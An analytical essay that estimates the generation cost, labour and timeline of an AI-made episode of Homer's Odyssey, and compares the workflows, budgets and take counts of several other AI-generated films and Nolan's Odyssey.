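The best recent figure comes from *Hell Grind*, a feature by the AI video company Higgsfield. According to the company's press text, which appears in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, the team generated 16,181 clips for the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. Higgsfield advertised this ratio as a sign of precision and hard work, so it had little reason to understate it.

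Kévin Mendiboure, a French director who made the short *Catacombs* alone, counted 3,229 generations and said, "You never get the right shot on the first generation." That total includes still images, and Creative Bloq's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026) doesn't give the number of finished shots. If we guess that half the generations were video and that the film has 100 shots, Mendiboure averaged about 16 takes per shot.

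Reasonable estimates for takes per shot are therefore 5 (low), 20 (middle) and 64 (high). The middle figure is close to the guess for *Catacombs*. The number of shots is probably between 105 and 140.

| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 105 | 105 | 140 | 1.3 |
| Takes per shot | 5 | 20 | 64 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per take | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Price per second | $0.07 | $0.14 | $0.25 | 3.6 |
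| Video generated | 53 minutes | 4.7 hours | 24.9 hours | 28 |
| Generation cost | $221 | $2,352 | $22,400 | 102 |

The high estimate is about a hundred times the low one, and the number of takes accounts for more of that gap than the other three assumptions combined. With 64 takes instead of 20 and everything else unchanged, the middle estimate rises from $2,352 to $7,526. Switching from 720p to 1080p instead raises it to $4,200.

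A filmmaker can avoid paying full price for most takes. Mendiboure tested prompts in a fast, low-quality mode and switched to high quality only when a prompt worked. With Grok Imagine, 16 tests of each shot at 480p and four final takes at 1080p would cost $1,915 for the whole episode. That is less than half the cost of making all 20 takes at 1080p, and slightly less than the cost at 720p. The filmmaker still needs several final takes because running a successful prompt again gives a different result.

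Budgets for other AI films suggest that the middle estimate could be too low. Higgsfield says it spent $400,000 on computing for the 95 minutes of *Hell Grind*, or about $29,000 for every seven minutes. In November, the head of Studio Meta-K, a Korean AI film studio, said that generation for a 100-minute film could cost $366,000, according to Фильм Про's *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы* (2026). That is nearly $26,000 for every seven minutes. Both figures are above the high estimate, but neither film-maker was describing Grok Imagine's prices, and the Korean figure was a warning about how expensive such films can be. Higgsfield also runs the platform it used, and No Film School suspected in *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* that the budget was just what the generations cost, or would cost, there.

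The best single guess for the cost of the *Odyssey* episode is still a few thousand dollars, but $20,000 or more wouldn't be surprising. The head of Studio Meta-K argued that AI companies are selling generation at a loss to win customers, and that prices could rise tenfold. A tenfold rise would take the middle estimate to about $23,500. Google's price cut is evidence against such a rise, at least for now.

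### What people's time adds

None of these figures includes wages, writing, voices, music, sound or editing.

Generating the video takes up a small share of the time. At the speed xAI gave for the fast version of Video 1.5, the 2,100 takes in the middle estimate would need about 19 hours of generation at 720p, and users can run several at once. A program could submit all 2,100 requests through the API in three and a half minutes, but that would be a bad way to make a film because filmmakers look at each take to decide what to change in the next.

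Mendiboure's hours are a better guide. *Catacombs* took 242 hours over one month, or about four and a half minutes per generation. Some generations took between eight and 18 minutes to finish, and he edited and planned the next shots while he waited. The time spent on each shot varied widely. He spent about ten hours on a ten-second helicopter transition, but found calm dialogue scenes the hardest part of the film because the model kept putting the camera on the wrong side of the actors. The *Odyssey* episode also includes a long argument scene.

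If the makers of the episode worked at Mendiboure's average pace and made one still for every video take, the middle estimate implies 4,200 generations and about 315 hours of work. At an assumed $50 an hour, that labour would cost $15,750, nearly seven times the cost of the video itself. In that case, a director who knows when to stop making takes would save much more money than a discount on Grok Imagine.

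The proportions were reversed on *Hell Grind*, going by the reported figures. The Philippine Herald gives a total cost of under $500,000, which leaves at most $100,000 for everything except computing. Shared among 15 people over the 14 days of generation, that would be about $476 a day each, with nothing left for the script, the preparation or the sound. Either the team was paid little or the total leaves out some costs.

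Complete budget figures for shorter projects are rare. Artlist, a company that licenses music and stock footage, spent about $38,000 on *The Arc*, a short science fiction series that relied heavily on AI, according to gen-ai.news' *Can AI Make a Sci-Fi Series for $38,000?* (2026). 新京报's *AI长片做出来了，还需算清成本账* (2026) reported that experienced Chinese teams of three to eight people can make some AI short dramas for 15,000 to 20,000 yuan, roughly $2,000 to $3,000. A studio like Wonder, with salaried staff in London and an American client, would almost certainly charge more than that, even if generating the video were free.

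### Ninety-three days

The seven-minute episode came out 93 days after Musk's post of 22 July. At that rate, a two-hour film would take 1,594 days, or more than four years.

Nobody outside the production knows when the work began or how many people did it. SpaceXAI was promoting an *Odyssey* trailer in June, so planning may have started before Musk's post. But if the makers relied on reference voices, which were released on 31 July, they made most of the dialogue scenes in 84 days or less, unless SpaceXAI gave them early access. They may also have spent much of that time waiting for script approval.

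More people can shorten the work. One team can generate the Cyclops while another generates Penelope's hall, as long as both use the same pictures of Odysseus. Later episodes can also reuse the portraits, voices and sets from the first. But the remaining story has more places and monsters, and The Information reported that SpaceX's AI group has since laid off most of the people who worked on the generator.

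Films of similar length can take very different amounts of time to make. Higgsfield says generating the 95 minutes of *Hell Grind* took 14 days, and *Boss*, another AI feature, took 30 days. The Chinese animated feature *疍家风云*, which runs about 100 minutes and came out on 5 December, took 19 months and more than 100 people. It combines AI with conventional computer animation, and video generation alone took 13 or 14 months, about 30 times as long as on *Hell Grind*. The team built its fight scenes by cutting usable moments out of large numbers of clips. Sometimes the clips didn't fit together in the edit, and the team had to go back to the storyboard. The chief director, Li Wei, told the audience at the Beijing premiere that the past year or two had been more tiring than making a traditional film. The team could not say how much money AI had saved, because it had never made a comparable film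 without it.

Li's complaint is common. In September, Seitz (2026) reported much the same from American AI filmmakers in *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*.

Atomico, one of Wonder's investors, is more optimistic. Its *Wonder Studios* page says the company lets creators make cinematic content "in days instead of months". The three months between Musk's promise and the episode don't rule this out. If eight people shared the 315 hours equally, each would have about a week's work. A real team couldn't divide the work so evenly, because the editor needs clips to edit and the director has to look at everything, but a small studio could plausibly generate seven minutes in a couple of weeks. The claim is harder to believe if it includes writing a good script and getting a client to agree to it.

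### Beside Nolan's *Odyssey*

Christopher Nolan's production lasted 91 days, according to Briefly's *Christopher Nolan Used an Epic Amount of Film on The Odyssey*. That is almost exactly the time between Musk's post and the episode, though it doesn't include preparation or editing. Nolan's crew shot the footage for a film of almost three hours, much of it on the open sea instead of in a studio tank. The film cost about $250 million, or roughly $1.4 million per finished minute.

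Nolan said the crew shot more than two million feet of film. An IMAX camera uses about 337 feet a minute, so if all of it was IMAX film, the crew recorded about 99 hours and used roughly one minute in 34. By the middle estimate, the makers of the AI episode generated 4.7 hours of footage and used seven minutes, or one minute in 40. By this rough measure, the two productions discarded a similar share of their footage.

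Wasted takes cost more on Nolan's set than in Grok Imagine. If a wave hits the boat at the wrong moment, Nolan has to turn the boat round while the production pays the actors and crew to wait. Generating another eight seconds of sea in Grok Imagine costs $1.12. However, Nolan can avoid some retakes by telling Matt Damon what was wrong with the last take.

The gap looks even larger per minute, at $1.4 million for Nolan's film and $336 for the middle estimate, but the $336 excludes skilled labour, while Nolan's figure covers thousands of hours of it. Higgsfield's comparison has a similar problem. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports the company's estimate that a conventional version of *Hell Grind* would have cost $50 million, a hundred times its actual budget. Nobody had offered to spend that much on the film, so it's hard to call the difference a saving.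 Creative Bloq was wary of the company's claims in general, since the film's supposed Cannes premiere was a side event near the festival.

### Can a worse *Odyssey* still pay?

In *Elon Musk's 'Odyssey' and the Coming Mockbuster Wave*, published in the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler when Musk had only promised his version, Barmack argued that a cheap film can make money without being as good as Nolan's. A mockbuster is a low-budget film that imitates a blockbuster, usually with a similar title. Universal, the studio behind Nolan's film, spent about $125 million marketing it, and some of that spending also made people curious about Odysseus in general. Homer is in the public domain, so anyone with a video model can offer those people another version.

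Barmack recalls that mockbusters once worked for Netflix at a few hundred thousand dollars a title, and thinks they could work even better at a few thousand. If each viewer brings in $2, a $300,000 film needs 150,000 viewers to break even, while a $3,000 film needs 1,500. Because Universal is paying to keep the *Odyssey* in the news, 1,500 people might well click on a mockbuster by mistake.

The cost estimates for the episode support only part of this. Scaled up to a ninety-minute film, they come to about $2,800 in the low case, $30,000 in the middle case and $288,000 in the high case, excluding labour. A film could therefore be made for Barmack's few thousand dollars only with the cheaper, older model, five takes per shot and unpaid labour. It would probably look worse than the episode, which many viewers mocked. A film made with as many takes as *Hell Grind* would cost about as much as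 the old mockbusters did.

The low cost also creates competition. If one person can make an *Odyssey* for $3,000, so can hundreds of others, and they all have to share the viewers that Universal's advertising brings in. X's contest had already produced free ones before the episode came out. A well-known name or a large account then becomes more valuable than the film, which favours Musk over an independent filmmaker.

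SpaceXAI's episode isn't a typical mockbuster. It came out three months after Nolan's film opened, when most of the film's advertising was over, and people could watch it on X without buying a ticket. The connection with Nolan helped it get attention, since nearly every article about it mentioned his film. But its main purpose was presumably to sell Grok Imagine. Unlike a mockbuster, which can disappoint customers who have already paid, it had to make people want to use the video generator. According to Barmack, Musk also suggested putting $100 million into an AI *Odyssey* with Mel Gibson, which is about 42,500 times the middle estimate for seven minutes of video.

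## Other AI films whose makers described their methods

Several people who made AI films in 2026 have said far more about their work than Walker and Wonder Studios have. The closest comparison is the three-minute short that Musk shared with his July promise, because it has the same hero and was made with the same generator.

### The clip Musk shared

Heavy Pulp, a creative studio that posts on X, made a short film with Grok Imagine. It shows Odysseus in gold armour on a beach with a fleet anchored behind him, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie* (2026). Heavy Pulp also posted a thread about its method, but the newspaper didn't report its contents.

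When Musk shared the short on 22 July, the public version of Video 1.5 could only animate stills. SpaceXAI added text-only prompts nine days later, so Heavy Pulp either made stills first, used the older model or had early access. Stills are the most likely, because many filmmakers prefer to start from them. Early access is also plausible, because in June a Grok Imagine trailer for Homer's *Iliad* passed 18 million views, and Musk and Heavy Pulp talked publicly about extending the format into a full film.

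Critics found a lot of mistakes for a three-minute film. Besides the foam earplugs, Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* (2026) lists a medieval-looking sword, helmets closer to those of Roman legionaries, and water running over Odysseus's back against the direction of the sea. RedShark News' *Elon Musk claims Grok will make a 'historically accurate' Odyssey* calls the short poor even by the standards of AI film, and notes that the position of the rowers at the back of a galley makes it unclear which way they are heading.

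All of these mistakes except the water are visible in a single frame, so a person checking stills could have caught them before animating anything. The earplugs may have come from the wording of the prompt. A prompt that mentions earplugs will probably produce the modern kind, because most pictures with that label show them. "Beeswax" would have been a better word, but only for the crew, since Odysseus has nothing in his ears in the poem.

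Boats were still a weak spot three months and one model update later, as the motionless oars in the October episode showed.

### *Odysseus: The Fall*

A London company called Fountain 0 announced a 135-minute AI *Odyssey* three days before Nolan's film opened, Fstoppers reported. The announcement came eight days before Musk promised a full-length one. Its director, Ash Koosha, worked on the film part-time for three months, according to The A.V. Club. The tools included Kling for video, Google's Nano Banana for still images and the chatbot Claude for editing the script, according to the newsletter Generative AI Art.

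Koosha used his own face for Odysseus and found twelve likenesses for the film among people he knew. People also recorded the voices. Before the announcement, Koosha had said in Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made* that the company had licensed ten faces and voices for its next film and that their owners would get a share of the profits.

Casting real faces might have helped the October episode, in which critics couldn't tell the bearded men apart, because twelve real people look different from one another. But casting them doesn't keep each face the same. John Walker (2026), a Kotaku journalist and not the episode's director, noticed in *Someone's Made A 135 Minutes AI Slop Version Of The Odyssey* that Odysseus changed from moment to moment in the trailer. He also saw a group of rock-throwers change shape and colour between cuts. They are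 probably the Laestrygonians, giants who smash most of the fleet with boulders in Book 10.

Koosha has described his working order most fully for his previous film, *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute drama about the January 2026 protests in Tehran. He told Rotten Tomatoes that he began with a screenplay, then blocked the scenes (decided where people stand and how they move) and planned how to divide each sequence into shots before he generated the pictures. Music, sound mixing, editing and colour correction came afterwards. Koosha said the visuals were the only part that AI generated completely.

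Koosha did not follow this order strictly. Thirty minutes into the production, he went back and changed the locations and story of about fifteen minutes of scenes. He was describing the earlier film, but he probably worked in a similar way on *Odysseus: The Fall*.

John Walker suspected that Koosha built *Dreams of Violets* as a series of vignettes about different characters so that he would not have to keep the same faces consistent for 75 minutes. Much of Homer's poem would suit that approach. The Cyclops, Circe and Calypso each live on their own island, so a filmmaker does not have to match an island's inhabitants after leaving it. Only Odysseus, his ship and some of his crew have to stay the same throughout. The October episode instead begins with the part of the story with a family, a household and a crowd of similar warriors, who all appear in more than one scene.

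The reported budget of *Odysseus: The Fall* helps check the episode's estimated cost. Fstoppers puts the budget in the mid five figures, and ThePrint's *The Odyssey gets an AI adaptation* (2026) reports that it covered only the credits for using the AI models. John Walker took it to mean about $50,000. That is $370 per finished minute, or about $2,600 for seven minutes, close to the middle estimate of $2,352 for generating the episode's video. The match is partly luck because Kling and Grok Imagine have different prices, but it suggests that a few thousand dollars is a realistic estimate for a director who doesn't generate 64 takes per shot.

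Fountain 0 has a commercial reason to advertise a low figure. Koosha told Rotten Tomatoes that he was developing filmmaking tools at the company, and John Walker described the film as a demonstration of software that Fountain 0 hopes to sell.

Some reactions were savage, and Fstoppers quoted "rancid slop" among the milder ones. People complained about stilted dialogue and lifeless faces. In July, they had only a teaser to judge. Pooya Koosha, the director's brother and collaborator, wanted to hold the film back until at least late summer to avoid overloading viewers, according to GamesRadar+'s *The Odyssey AI filmmakers promise they're not "going against" Christopher Nolan*.

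### A contact sheet and a bedroom performance

Jenny Krakovsky had directed commercials and documentaries for ten years before she started *Boss*, a gangster comedy about housewives in 1960s Liverpool who take over their husbands' crime business. She had had the script for years but couldn't finance the film. Gregory Agency's *What one filmmaker learned making a feature film with AI in 30 days* (2026) describes how she then gave herself 30 days to make it with AI tools and published a video diary as she went.

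When she first tried AI video, Krakovsky wrote an essay-length prompt for every shot. For *Boss*, she used one long sentence that specified the camera, the lens, 1960s Liverpool and a documentary look. She also supplied a *contact sheet*, a page of small reference pictures. She had to restate the period perhaps once while making the whole feature.

The model sometimes added details of Liverpool that the prompt didn't mention. Krakovsky's script called for washing lines across the street during a car chase, and all of the roughly 20 clips she generated for the scene included them. When she then asked for an aerial view of the neighbourhood without mentioning washing, the model still included it in the backyards.

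The same trick is riskier for Homer. A few words can point the model towards the real Liverpool of the 1960s because photographers took countless pictures of it, but there are no photographs of Bronze Age Ithaca. "Bronze Age Greece" instead points the model towards paintings, films and video games, many of them wrong in the same ways. That may be why Heavy Pulp's Greeks have Roman-looking helmets and the episode's ships look Viking. A contact sheet of museum objects would have been more useful to Walker than it was to Krakovsky.

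Some filmmakers start with a much larger stock of images. PJ's Newsletter, which covers AI filmmaking, describes *The Patchwright*, a 20-minute film that took four months. Its maker, Zach, had already spent eleven months releasing two or three episodes a week set in the same world. Before he wrote the film, he had tens of thousands of Midjourney images, established characters and an invented alphabet, so the four-month figure greatly understates how long the work took. The *Odyssey* makers could have had a similar advantage only if somebody had been collecting Greek material before Musk's post.

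A singer in *Boss* kept delivering a garage-rock song flatly, and pictures didn't help. Krakovsky wanted the energy of the punk singer Iggy Pop, so she filmed herself performing the song in her bedroom and gave the clip to the model as a reference.

Another filmmaker, van gogh pretzel 1998, used this method more widely in *Next Floor*, an AI remake of Denis Villeneuve's short of the same name. The filmmaker describes recording self-tapes, the home videos actors send to auditions, and using motion control to transfer the expressions to generated faces in some sequences. The remake took three weeks, about 120 hours and almost 1,000 generated images and videos. It appears on the website of Higgsfield, the AI video company behind *Hell Grind*.

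For *Apartment*, a 60-minute horror film, the Korean studio CJ ENM filmed real actors on a green-screen stage in four days and generated the settings with Google's Nano Banana and Veo 3, according to Chaban (2026), who was writing for Google. This avoids having to generate faces and acting, which were the hardest problems of the *Odyssey* episode, but it requires a stage, a crew and a cast, which many AI filmmakers are trying to do without.

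Krakovsky considered human performance the technology's biggest gap. She also missed the oval background blurs of light that an anamorphic lens produces, and planned to fix that herself.

*Boss* was not finished after 30 days. Later in July, Krakovsky still had plenty to correct, including details that drifted between shots. For example, a character might end up in the wrong place in a phone box. The 30 days are therefore a reasonable guide to how long it takes to generate a feature, but not to finish it.

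### Long prompts, short prompts and storyboards

Donovan Marsh, a South African director, made the submarine thriller *Hunter Killer* with Gerard Butler for $40 million. He has since co-founded Dragon Studios AI. He told TechCentral that he could make the same film with AI for a hundredth of the money. He uses eight to eleven tools on a project and chooses each for what it does best.

Marsh thinks simple prompts work better than detailed ones. He compares the model to a brilliant foreign cinematographer who speaks little of his language, so he gives it an outline and lets it create the shot. The team behind *Hell Grind* wrote detailed prompts. Bleasdale cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of 3,000 words for every 15 seconds of video. If that applied to all 95 minutes, the prompts would total 1.14 million words, roughly nine times the length of Homer's *Odyssey* in English. Much of the text,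 such as character descriptions, was presumably repeated across prompts.

A short prompt is enough when almost any good picture will do, or when reference images supply the details. Marsh's method suits a shot of the open sea, for example. But if Penelope has to stand to the left of the hearth because she stood there in the last shot, the prompt or a reference image must specify her position. Long prompts don't guarantee a good film. In *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes*, a JoBlo writer who watched all of *Hell Grind* with an open mind thought it "screamed 'AI' from beginning to end" and came out less convinced by AI features than before.

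Marsh's first major project, *Dragon Hunter*, is about a township boy who finds a fossil worth millions. By the end of March 2026, its first ten minutes were online and had won awards at AI film festivals. Marsh predicted that AI features of blockbuster quality would arrive by the end of the year. He said the remaining obstacle was getting generated actors to give consistent, nuanced performances for 90 minutes. Krakovsky, whose career was much smaller, came to the same view.

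The critics of the *Odyssey* episode agree with them. Filmmakers disagree less about using AI for music. Krakovsky used it for her score, and Marsh thinks generated music is already as good as a top composer's.

Marsh also said that storyboard artists, who draw a film shot by shot before it is made, were no longer needed, but Obsidian Studio hires them. AceShowbiz reports that they include Marc Vena, who worked on *Logan*, and Tani Kunitake, who worked on *Black Panther*. Their drawings help the team understand a scene before deciding where to use AI. The Walker in that article is Wes Walker, not Dev Walker.

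AceShowbiz produced the article with AI assistance, but Obsidian's credits support it. NewsChimp's *Obsidian Reimagines Paris in Generative AI for Longchamp with "Paris Vertigo"* lists Vena as head of story and Kunitake as storyboard support on a film for the French luxury brand. It also credits Anton Tammi with the concept and script, Audrey Mascina with directing, and three people with art direction. An advertiser can pay for a crew like that. Runway, which sells AI video tools and presents Obsidian as a satisfied customer, says the studio has 27 employees.

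Native Foreign, which has worked with Wonder Studios, also draws first. In Adobe's *Storytelling reimagined* (2025), the company's Nik Kleverov, who made one of the *Beyond the Loop* films, described how the team made a trailer for an animated series. They began with a concept and a script, drew storyboards by hand and designed the world. They cast human actors for all the characters and used some of the improvisations from the main voice session in the trailer. Adobe was promoting its own tools, but the account doesn't credit them with the drawing or the acting.

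A storyboard settles details that a script leaves open. In *aivs*, the programmer Arrow (2026) gives the example of Joe, who comes out from behind the engine of a broken-down car and makes a joke. A reader understands this at once, but a filmmaker also has to decide where Joe is standing and whether the camera can see him come round the car. If these details aren't specified, a video model may show him walking through the car.

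Arrow's answer is a program called AIVS. The coding agent Codex reads the screenplay and designs the shots, an image model makes the first frame of each, and Codex inspects the frames before writing instructions for the movement. Arrow published this two days after the *Odyssey* episode came out. The program had only reached a three-shot test, and its automatic critic and editor needed more work, but it means that a well-planned sequence no longer proves a person planned it.

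In another experiment, the AI model Kimi K3 wrote and directed a 90-second version of the poem from a very short brief, according to *The Making of THE ODYSSEY*. The pictures are much simpler, made entirely of letters and symbols, so the model could write a program to draw them instead of using a video generator. The film also avoids the problem of inconsistent faces because it shows hardly any. The claim that no human touched a pixel deserves some caution, because the making-of account starts to describe the brief for a different project, a Boeing 747, before correcting the mistake.

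### The methods side by side

| Film | Script | Storyboard or shot plan | Reference images | Filmed performance | Tools | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Pulp's short | Unclear | Unclear | Probably stills | Unclear | Grok Imagine, perhaps others | Unclear |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | Edited with Claude | Probably blocked first | Real people's faces | None reported, but human voices | At least three | Probably Koosha |
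| *Boss* | Krakovsky, years earlier | Unclear | Contact sheet | Krakovsky, for the singer | Several | Krakovsky picked and corrected clips |
| *Dragon Hunter* | Unclear | Probably no storyboard artist | Unclear | Unclear | Eight to eleven per project | Unclear |
| *Paris Vertigo* | Anton Tammi | Vena and Kunitake | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Native Foreign's trailer | Written before the drawings | Hand-drawn | World designs | Actors' voices | Unclear | Unclear |
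| *Odyssey* episode | No writer named | Unknown | Probable | No sign of any | Grok Imagine, perhaps others | Walker and Wonder Studios, according to Loupia |

The makers who describe their order of work, including Koosha, Krakovsky and Native Foreign, developed the story before the pictures. Kévin Mendiboure, who made *Catacombs* alone, told Creative Bloq that the script was the most important part of any film, with or without AI. *Next Floor* needed no new story because Villeneuve had already supplied one.

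They have a motive for saying so, because many viewers are hostile to AI films and a director who talks about the screenplay seems less like someone who pressed a button. Koosha didn't like to call *Dreams of Violets* an AI film. Still, Krakovsky's script had existed for years and Obsidian's credits list storyboard artists, so their claims aren't only public relations.

These filmmakers also generate more than they use, but the amounts vary widely. Krakovsky generated 20 clips for a whole car chase. If she cut ten shots from them, she used two clips per shot, compared with 64 for *Hell Grind*. A chase is easier to generate because nobody has to speak, the shots are short, and one good clip can supply several. The *Odyssey* makers may have needed few takes for the battle and many for the argument between Odysseus and Penelope.

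### What the episode has in common with them

Viewers can't tell from a finished film whether it had a storyboard. The cutting between Telemachus training and his father fighting looks planned, but an editor could have assembled it afterwards from clips made for separate scenes. The Viking ships are also poor evidence that there was no storyboard, because an artist can draw the right composition without giving the model a picture of the right ship.

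The episode clearly didn't use the method of *Apartment*, because the complaints about the characters' teeth, hair and skin would make little sense if real actors were on screen.

Performances like Krakovsky's are harder to rule out. Grok Imagine could edit existing clips, so the makers could have filmed somebody slamming a table and asked the model to turn him into Odysseus. Critics found the acting robotic, which suggests that the makers rarely did this or that the edits preserved too little of the performance. Nothing in the reviews suggests that the makers licensed real faces, as Koosha did. If they had, the warriors would probably have been easier to tell apart.

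Viewers also can't tell from a finished film how many tools its makers used. Marsh's eight to eleven may be high, but even Koosha used at least three, each for a different job. That adds to the doubt that the episode was made with Grok Imagine alone, even though it can generate stills, video and sound.

The length of the *Odyssey* episode doesn't indicate the size of its crew. *How I Made a Blockbuster AI Short Film on a $125/Month Subscription* describes *SIMULATION*, a story film by the musician DAJAI.IO that also lasts seven minutes. He made it without a crew in two months, for roughly $200. That is close to the low estimate of $221 for generating the *Odyssey* episode, although it is hard to compare a subscription with a price per second. Walker could have made the episode nearly alone, with the studio helping only at the end, or a team could have made it from storyboards like Obsidian's.

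The most likely workflow lies between those two. Somebody wrote or commissioned a script, then made portraits of at least the main characters and stills for many of the shots. Walker or the studio's staff animated each still several times with Grok Imagine, and Walker and Wonder edited the results. This fits the tool, the studio's earlier films and the way Koosha and Krakovsky worked. The least certain part is whether anyone drew or blocked the scenes first.
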